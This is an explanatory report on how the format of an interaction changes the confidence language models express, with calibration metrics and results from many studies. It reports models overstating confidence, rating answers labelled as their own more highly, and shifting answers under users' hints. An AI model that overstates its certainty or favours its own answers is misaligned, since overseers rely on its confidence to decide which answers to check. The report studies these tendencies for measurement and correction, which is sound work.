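# How the Format of an Interaction Changes the Confidence Language Models Express in Their Answers

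## What is a model's confidence, and how is it measured?

A language model's confidence is a number or phrase that stands for how likely its answer is to be right. It matters because an overseer, who may be a person or another program, has to decide whether to accept, check or reject the answer.

The confidence a model expresses often differs between interaction formats, even when the model is equally accurate in each. Suppose a model is asked when the Suez Canal opened. In a single question, a user types this into a chat window and adds "how sure are you?" In a form, a program sends a prompt with one field for the answer and one for a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. In a conversation, the question might come up on the tenth turn, after the user has mentioned always believing it was 1859 (the year the digging began). In an agentic task, which the model carries out over many steps with tools,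 it might search the web, build a timeline of Egyptian history, save the file and then report how sure it is of the dates. The model may well answer 1869 all four times but express different levels of confidence, and an overseer usually sees the level from only one format.

### Four ways to get a number

The obvious way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it. Stated confidence, which most researchers call verbalized confidence, is whatever the model writes in reply, such as "85%" or "fairly likely". Measuring it requires only sending the model text and reading its reply. Phrases must be converted into numbers, and there is no agreed way to do this. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, took the number for each phrase from a survey of 123 people on social media. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident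 in Their Own Responses*, spaced seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" evenly between 0 and 1.

Another way is to ask the same question many times, independently, and see how often the answers agree. This is sampled confidence, or self-consistency. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, write it as

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

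where $\tilde{Y}$ is the answer under test, the $\hat{Y}_i$ are $M$ further answers, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If seven runs in ten produce 1869, the confidence is 0.7. This also works on text alone, but it costs $M$ times as much, and somebody has to rule on whether "1869" and "November 1869" are the same answer (Tian and colleagues gave that job to another model). It has an obvious blind spot too. A model that makes the same mistake every time gets 100%.

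Token-probability confidence comes from the machinery that produces the text. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens would make every long answer look doubtful, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean:

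$$c = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6, where the plain product would be 0.36. The method measures how naturally the words follow one another, which is not quite whether they are true. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word fits but the claim is false. Paraphrases can also lower the score, because probability is split between "Washington" and "George Washington" even though they are the same answer.

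P(True) avoids some of these problems. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, has the model answer a question and then shows it the question again with its "proposed answer". The prompt offers two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and stops just before the choice. P(True) is the probability the model puts on "(A)". The model judges a whole answer, as it does when it states a confidence, but the number comes from its token probabilities, not from what it writes.

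Measuring token-probability confidence requires access to the model's token probabilities, as does P(True) in its original form. Anyone running an open-weight model has this access, but customers of commercial models often do not. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a contributor quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Anthropic's developer documentation page *OpenAI SDK 相容性* lists the token-probability field as always empty in its OpenAI-compatible interface. The evidence for Google is thin, consisting only of a user's complaint, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, which reports that those models return no probabilities although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

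A workaround for P(True) is to ask the true-or-false question many times and count how often the model answers "true". Tian and colleagues did this, and they also estimated what they call the model's "conditional probabilities" by sampling ten answers and taking the share of the most common one. In this report's terms, that second measure is sampled confidence, though other authors cite the result as a comparison with token probabilities.

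### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be judged by its calibration and its discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the overall level of confidence. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain there every day is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

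Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 42 of them right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 22 right. Its average confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 64%, so its overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) is 14 percentage points.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

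$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here the 90% group is right 70% of the time and the 60% group 55% of the time, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.70 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.55 - 0.60| = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14.$$

The ECE equals the overconfidence here because confidence is too high in both groups. If it had been too high in one group and too low in the other, the errors would have cancelled in the overconfidence figure but not in the ECE.

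The Brier score skips the bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

A right answer at 90% adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the total, and a wrong one adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$. At 60%, the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is $42(0.01) + 18(0.81) + 22(0.16) + 18(0.36) = 25$, or 0.25 per answer over 100 answers. A model that wrote "50%" after every answer would also score 0.25, so by this measure the varied confidences are no improvement.

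AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination only. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{+}n_{-}}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}\{c_i > c_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}\{c_i = c_j\}\Bigr)$$

Pairing each of the 64 right answers with each of the 36 wrong ones gives 2,304 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in $42 \times 18 = 756$ of them. The two tie in $42 \times 18 + 22 \times 18 = 1{,}152$ pairs, and each tie counts as half, which adds 576. The result is $1{,}332 / 2{,}304 \approx 0.58$, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

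Suppose 20 points are subtracted from every confidence, so that 90% becomes 70% and 60% becomes 40%. The larger group's confidence now matches its accuracy exactly, the smaller group's is 15 points too low, and ECE falls to $0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.06$. AUROC stays at 0.58 because it depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence, which the subtraction doesn't change. If the smaller group had been right 40% of the time, the subtraction would have reduced ECE to zero.

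| Confidence attached to the same 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as the model gave them | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 70% and 40%, after subtracting 20 points | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| 64% for every answer | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The number in the last row carries no information about any particular answer, yet it beats the model's own confidence on two of the three measures. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, found the same thing in a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each, where a constant guess got an ECE of 0, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. In the same simulation, an estimator based only on each question's difficulty, ignoring the answers, reached an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. So even a high AUROC can come from telling hard questions from easy ones, without any ability to tell a good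 answer from a bad one to the same question.

The two properties affect an overseer differently. An overseer might accept any answer with a confidence of 80% or above and check the rest. In the example, this means accepting 60 answers, including 18 of the 36 errors. If every confidence were 20 points lower and the threshold stayed the same, the overseer would check all 100 answers. If the threshold also dropped to 60%, the same 18 errors would get through as before. An overseer who knows about a shift in level can therefore correct for it with a new threshold. Poor ordering is worse, because no threshold can recover information that the confidence does not contain.

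Published ECE values can be hard to compare because papers calculate them differently. Kim and Kang use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score the model's confidence in all four options of a multiple-choice question, three of which are wrong, so their ECE is not comparable with one computed only on chosen answers. The choice of estimator seems to have a small effect. When Kim and Kang replaced their binned ECE with other estimators, the difference in ECE between stated and token-probability confidence changed by 0.027 or less on average.

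### Early experiments, 2022–2023

Kadavath and colleagues mainly tested base models, which are trained to predict text and have not had the post-training that turns a model into an assistant and can worsen calibration. The models had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, calibration improved with size, and the largest models were well calibrated. But this calibration depended on a favorable format. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model tended not to pick the new option.

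P(True) was also sensitive to its prompt. Without worked examples, it was poorly calibrated and tended to stay near 50%. With twenty examples, calibration became reasonable, and showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped further on short answers. People usually summarize the paper by its title, but the word "mostly" in that title deserves more attention than it tends to get, because much of the qualification concerns format.

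A year later, Tian and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a number. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on three sets of factual questions. On trivia, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for its sampled confidence. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.350 and its sampled confidence 0.445. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each lowered the ECE of its stated confidence to 0.198. But Claude 1's stated confidence was worse than its sampled confidence on science questions (0.265 compared with 0.216), and the results for Llama were mixed.

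Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna 13B and LLaMA 2 70B on eight datasets that included arithmetic, law and ethics. Stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, whether or not the answers were right. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.18, but its average AUROC was only 0.627. On one set of school mathematics problems, with a prompt to reason step by step, GPT-4 got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. This gave it an excellent ECE of 0.064, but because the stated confidence was always the same, an overseer could not have used it to decide which answers to check.

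Xiong and colleagues also found that agreement among five samples worked better than a single stated confidence for GPT-3.5, raising average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.730 and lowering average ECE from 0.250 to 0.187. This appears to contradict Tian and colleagues, but differences in the tasks may explain much of the discrepancy. Wrong answers to arithmetic problems tend to vary between samples, so disagreement reveals them, while a popular misconception is repeated in every sample. Sampling helped most on the mathematics problems, where AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.927. All these models are long out of date, so the numbers are only of historical interest, but the measures and most of the prompts are still in use.

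### What differs from one format to another

A chat and an agent's working session differ in many ways at once, so comparing confidence between them doesn't show which difference is responsible. The most basic difference is in the wording of the request and the scale it asks for. Kim and Kang isolated the effect of wording unusually well, though they measured token-probability confidence rather than stated confidence. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, all in their assistant versions) on four question sets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it.

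The same answers had an average token-probability confidence of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them, which asks for a guess and a probability. Most of the change came with the instructions, and moving the label "Answer:" from the end of the question to the start of the reply made little difference. Part of the rise is nearly automatic, because a model picks an answer that is probable under the prompt it is responding to. But AUROC also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, and it still rose from 0.573 to 0.730 when the researchers repeated the test with answers from a different prompt. The wording had changed how the answers ranked by confidence, which can't be corrected by subtracting the same amount from every score.

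Formats also differ in whom they present as the author of the answer. In a chat, hidden markup called the chat template labels each message as the user's or the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put identical answers under each label, using Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen3 (4B and 30B) and Gemma 3 (4B and 27B). Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a verbal scale. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points. The prompts for the percentage also changed "your answer" to "the answer", so a little of the effect could come from the wording.

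Formats also differ in how much conversation comes before the question. A single question has no history, while the tenth turn of a chat follows nine turns of the user's opinions and the model's own earlier commitments. Xiong and colleagues used such opinions to measure confidence. They gave GPT-3.5 misleading hints of the form "I think the answer might be..." and used the share of answers that stayed the same as a confidence score. This score separated right from wrong answers about as well as one based on rephrasing the question, with an average AUROC of 0.70.

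Tools add another kind of text, such as search results or the output of a program. An overseer may want this text to change the model's confidence. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right, and the predicted probability went up when the prompt included a relevant source document. This increase was appropriate, since a model is more likely to be right when it has the document. A comparison between formats therefore has to measure accuracy in each, because a change in confidence is worrying when accuracy doesn't change with it.

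Finally, measurements differ in when the model is asked for its confidence. It can estimate its chances before it starts, give a number along with its answer, or look back afterwards. The timing can matter even for trivia. When Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT for its probability in a separate turn after its guess, instead of together with it, ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.131 on trivia and from 0.234 to 0.340 on science questions. In an agentic task, hours of work and a long record of searches, edits and failed attempts can separate the estimate at the start from the one at the end.

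## How well calibrated is a model that answers one question in a chat?

A single question in a new chat is a natural baseline for the other formats because no earlier turns, documents or tools can affect the model's confidence. Most models are overconfident even here, but how overconfident depends heavily on the model and on how hard the questions are. For models in use in 2026, published figures for expected calibration error (ECE) range from below 0.10 to nearly 0.50.

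### Post-training and the chat template

A chat assistant differs from its base model because it has had post-training and receives messages through a chat template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the effects of these two differences separately on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They ran six open models in three versions each: the base model, the post-trained model with a plain-text prompt, and the post-trained model with its chat template. They took confidence from the probabilities of the letters A to D, so the models didn't have to state their confidence.

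| ECE on MMLU | Base model | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, post-training raised ECE by about 13 points (a point is 0.01) and the template raised it by a little under 3. Calibration got worse even though accuracy improved, by 3.7 points with post-training and 1.1 points with the template. Post-training added only 2 points of ECE for Llama 3.1 70B but 32 for Gemma 3 4B, which suggests that the details of each developer's training matter a great deal. The template worsened calibration in all six models, though the difference was negligible for Qwen3 4B. The prompts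 with and without the template also opened with slightly different sentences, and the template's average effect is small enough that the wording could account for some of it.

The researchers then presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the models directly how confident they were in it. Post-training was again the main source of error. The average ECE of P(True) was 0.096 for the base models, 0.272 after post-training and 0.288 with the template. For stated percentages, the averages were 0.393, 0.549 and 0.608. These are very high partly because three of every four answers tested are wrong, so a well-calibrated model would average 25% confidence. The template affected calibration less consistently here, and it lowered the ECE of P(True) for Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen3 models.

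Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier research for this effect of post-training, neither of which involves the chat format itself. Much post-training relies on a reward model, a second network that scores replies, and reward models tend to give confident replies higher scores whether or not they are correct. Training on human preferences can also concentrate probability on one favored answer at the expense of alternatives that may be right.

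### Who appears to have written the answer

The chat template also has a larger effect. The same six models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it was labeled as their own. The effect again varied widely between models. For stated percentages, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use this to improve calibration. After the model has answered, a program copies the answer into a new user message and asks how likely it is to be correct. This requires no retraining or access to the model's internals. In their tests, it reduced average ECE from 0.288 to 0.190 for P(True), from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages and from 0.501 to 0.240 for the verbal scale. The verbal scale's 0.240 is better than the base models' 0.340.

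Some of that improvement is easy to get, because almost anything that lowers confidence will improve ECE when most of the answers tested are wrong. The four options exclude one another, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared as the assistant's, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. The remedy therefore brings the total closer to 100% but leaves it too high. It is less clear whether the remedy also helps separate right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers report ECE and Brier scores but not AUROC. It may, since the gap was most visible among wrong answers that got almost no confidence as the user's and up to 60% as the assistant's, and lowering confidence in those would improve the ranking.

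They call the effect an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model trusts an answer on the assumption that it wouldn't have given one it doubted. They also contrast it with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, which should have pushed confidence the other way. But the two prompts differ in more than authorship:

- One asks about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".
- The assistant version takes three messages (question, answer, request for confidence), while the user version fits everything into one.
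- The user version presents "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", and no user claims to believe that answer. It resembles a page from a textbook more than a person's opinion, so it hardly tests sycophancy at all.

The assistant version presents each of the four options in turn as the assistant's answer, so the model is usually rating a choice it would not have made. The experiment therefore measures the effect of labeling text as the assistant's answer, which may differ from how strongly a model favors an answer it actually produced.

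In the paper's follow-up tests, the researchers removed the lettered options and had the models judge a single answer to an open question. On the open version of MMLU, the gap was 8 points for P(True), 17 for percentages and 20 for the verbal scale. In the same order, the gaps were 20, 10 and 14 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 9, 8 and 11 on TruthfulQA. The multiple-choice format therefore can't be the whole explanation, although removing it halved the P(True) gap on MMLU. The differences in wording and in the number of messages remain untested. Asking about "the answer" in both conditions would be an easy way to test the effect of wording.

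Other experiments suggest that the content of the answer matters too. Kim and Kang put answers from different sources into the same place in the assistant's reply, without identifying the source, and had their five small open models add only the probability. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer a probability 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, and about the same as the correct one. Because the source was hidden, the models may simply have given higher probabilities to answers they were already likely to produce. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), which tested a wider range of models, found that attribution had a weaker and less consistent effect in question answering than in its main experiments. The direction of the authorship effect seems fairly reliable, but its size in an ordinary chat is uncertain.

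### Stated confidence against token probabilities

Researchers have disagreed about whether a model's stated confidence is better than its token probabilities. Kim and Kang found that the result can depend on the text that precedes the answer when the researcher computes the answer's token probabilities. Many papers don't report this text.

In their experiment with fixed answers, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. This was clearly above the 0.568 for token-probability confidence after a bare question, but below the 0.757 for token-probability confidence after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, which measure had the better AUROC changed by more than chance could explain. The same was true of 8 combinations for ECE.

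Token-probability confidence had an average ECE of about 0.31 in both contexts, compared with 0.433 for stated confidence, but the errors in the two contexts mostly ran in opposite directions. Average confidence after a bare question was about 15%, which was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations. After the original prompt it was about 73%, which was above the accuracy in all 20. The difficulty of the questions therefore largely determines which context looks better calibrated. If a model gets 30% of the questions right, a confidence of 15% is off by 15 points and one of 73% by 43. If it gets 70% right, the errors are 55 points and 3.

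Of the instructions, the request for only a short guess had a much larger effect than the request for a probability. The shift also appeared in larger models, up to Qwen2.5-72B. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, the shift in AUROC was small and never changed which measure ranked the answers better. For free-text answers, it makes sense to compute token probabilities under the prompt that produced the answer, if someone will use them in that setting.

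Stated confidence also distinguishes poorly between correct answers and plausible wrong ones. When Kim and Kang supplied answers for the models to rate, a correct answer received only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer was rated higher in 32% of pairs and lower in 22%, and the rest were ties. Counting each tie as half, as AUROC does, raises the 32% to 55%. The models could recognize nonsense, rating answers taken from other questions at 18% on average. But the form of a correct answer made a bigger difference than the 5.6 points between right and wrong. On trivia questions, the dataset's standard form of an answer received 11 points more than another accepted form.

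Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 across questions but scored only about 0.55 between answers to the same question, which suggests that it mostly reflects how hard the question is. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers the models' own answers and the second covers pairs of answers supplied to them. It is still consistent with Xia and colleagues' warning, based on a simulation, that an estimator can rank answers well while ignoring their content.

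### Frontier models on single questions

Those experiments used small models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial ones, asking 15 models or settings the same 200 private multiple-choice questions three times each. A quarter of the questions require spatial reasoning, a quarter require precise calculation, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest ask about things that only someone who was there could know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question.

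| *ConfidenceBench* | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

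Guessing at random and stating 25% every time would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 did worse. The best models did about as well as the volunteer, and Claude Opus 4.6 was if anything underconfident on all four kinds of question. But these results probably make the models look better calibrated than they are. The prompt defines 25 as a random guess among four options, and for a quarter of the questions a model can easily tell that 25 is the right answer to give. The prompt also requires a data structure with a field for the probability, which makes it resemble a form.

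Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, got much worse figures from two models of the same generation, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. He asked each model how likely it was to solve a problem, had it try the problem with step-by-step reasoning, then showed it the question and its own answer and asked again.

| | ECE before answering | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
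| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence after answering had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.077 on trivia and 0.472 on logic puzzles. A single calibration figure for a model therefore means little unless readers know which questions were used to measure it. Translating the problems into Marathi changed the results surprisingly little, but calibration was much worse on questions about local news from the Marathi press.

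Psychologists have long known that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found this hard-easy effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the questions right. They were overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%, and all but Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. This may be simply because harder questions lower accuracy directly, while confidence is a noisy signal that falls less.

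The hard-easy effect helps explain the high calibration errors on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions selected because leading models had failed on them. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging and so penalizes large gaps more than ECE does. When the exam came out in early 2025, models typically had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists February 2026 calibration errors of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 67% for Kimi K2.5. By late 2026, the top model on the leaderboard had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%.

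Difficulty alone can't explain the calibration errors, because two models on the leaderboard with accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4% have calibration errors of 20% and 51%. Faulty answer keys may also make models look more overconfident than they are, since a confident, correct answer is marked wrong when the key is mistaken. An outside investigation in 2025 suggested that the key could be wrong for around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions.

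Newer models still differ in how they use the confidence scale. In one condition of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers at 90–100% confidence. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels, which better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The test involved searching documents, so it didn't purely measure calibration on single questions.

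### Does reasoning before answering help?

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (April 2025), Han, Lee and colleagues noticed that these two reasoning models had significantly lower calibration errors on *Humanity's Last Exam* than their predecessors.

Michael and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with a test called LifeEval. Each prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability, so the difficulty of each question is known exactly. Five reasoning models and six ordinary chat models were about equally accurate (54.2% and 52.8%), but the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models.

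The reasoning models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions more than the chat models did. The researchers calculated how fast overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. A slope of 0 means that confidence follows difficulty perfectly, and a slope of 1 means that it doesn't respond to difficulty. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1, so it was about as confident of guessing a lifespan to within a year as to within twenty. But the two groups also differ in age and size, and the prompt asked all the models to reason step by step, so this is not a pure test of reasoning.

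Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied how much one model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoned before answering. They cut its reasoning off at a set length, or added the word "Wait" to make it continue if it stopped too soon. Without reasoning, its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56 on 270 questions. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised AUROC to 0.80 and accuracy from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, 200 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but hardly changed accuracy (51% to 53%), so better answers can't explain the improvement.

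*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) suggests that reasoning improves calibration by bringing up alternatives. If a model is asked where Charles Babbage was born, its reasoning might go from Cambridge to London and back to Cambridge, and the confidence it states reflects how much its answer shifted. A separate model that read only the reasoning produced very similar confidence levels, which supports this explanation. Cutting off the reasoning of a model trained to rely on it may exaggerate the benefit, but the paper found that ordinary models also became better calibrated when their prompts included three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning.

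More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then stayed about the same at high effort (0.121). *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models to forecast quantities as ranges and counted how often the true value fell inside. Going from low to high effort raised that share from about 65% to 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 and hardly changed it for GPT-5.1. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made calibration worse, because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high. Something similar may have happened to Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Kale's logic puzzles, where both ECE and AUROC were worse after it wrote a full solution than before. Writing a long argument for a wrong answer can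 make a model more confident in that answer.

Reasoning models also tend to state only high confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones.

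Further training can fix some of this. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the reward

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The second term is the answer's Brier score, so overconfidence costs reward. ECE fell, but AUROC did not improve. This kind of training can reinforce only what the model already produces, and a model that almost never writes "40%" gets almost no feedback on that value. The trained model had learned a better average level without learning which answers to doubt. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, and its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

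## Do the scale and wording of a confidence form change the number?

A form-like prompt asks for confidence in a fixed field, on a fixed scale or in a required data structure. Its writer chooses the scale, the wording, when to ask and whether the model may decline to answer. Changing the scale or wording usually has little effect on average calibration, though it can move the confidence in a single answer by ten points or more. Timing can matter much more. In one model, asking for the number after the answer instead of with it lowered average confidence by 31 points.

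### The scale

Most forms use a scale from 0 to 100, but models use very little of it. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a whole number between 0 (no confidence) and 100 (certainty) on questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama-4-Maverick, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B. Each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), smaller assistant models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage.

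Dai and Wang then tried other scales and added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. To compare the scales, they used meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime"), a measure from the psychology of perception. It works by choosing a cutoff, counting any confidence above it as high, and comparing two shares. $H$ is the share of right answers that got high confidence, and $F$ is the share of wrong answers that did:

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

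The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. If a model gives high confidence to 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its meta-d′ is 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53. If it gives high confidence to the same share of both, its meta-d′ is 0.

In psychology, metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′, where d′ measures how well someone does the task. An efficiency of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the answers, and a lower value means that confidence reflects only some of that information.

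| Metacognitive efficiency | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
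| Average | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale was best for every model, but the gain was small. Average meta-d′ rose from 1.51 on the 0–100 scale to 1.59 on the 0–20 scale. In the example above, a rise of that size would reduce the share of wrong answers given high confidence from 40% to 37%.

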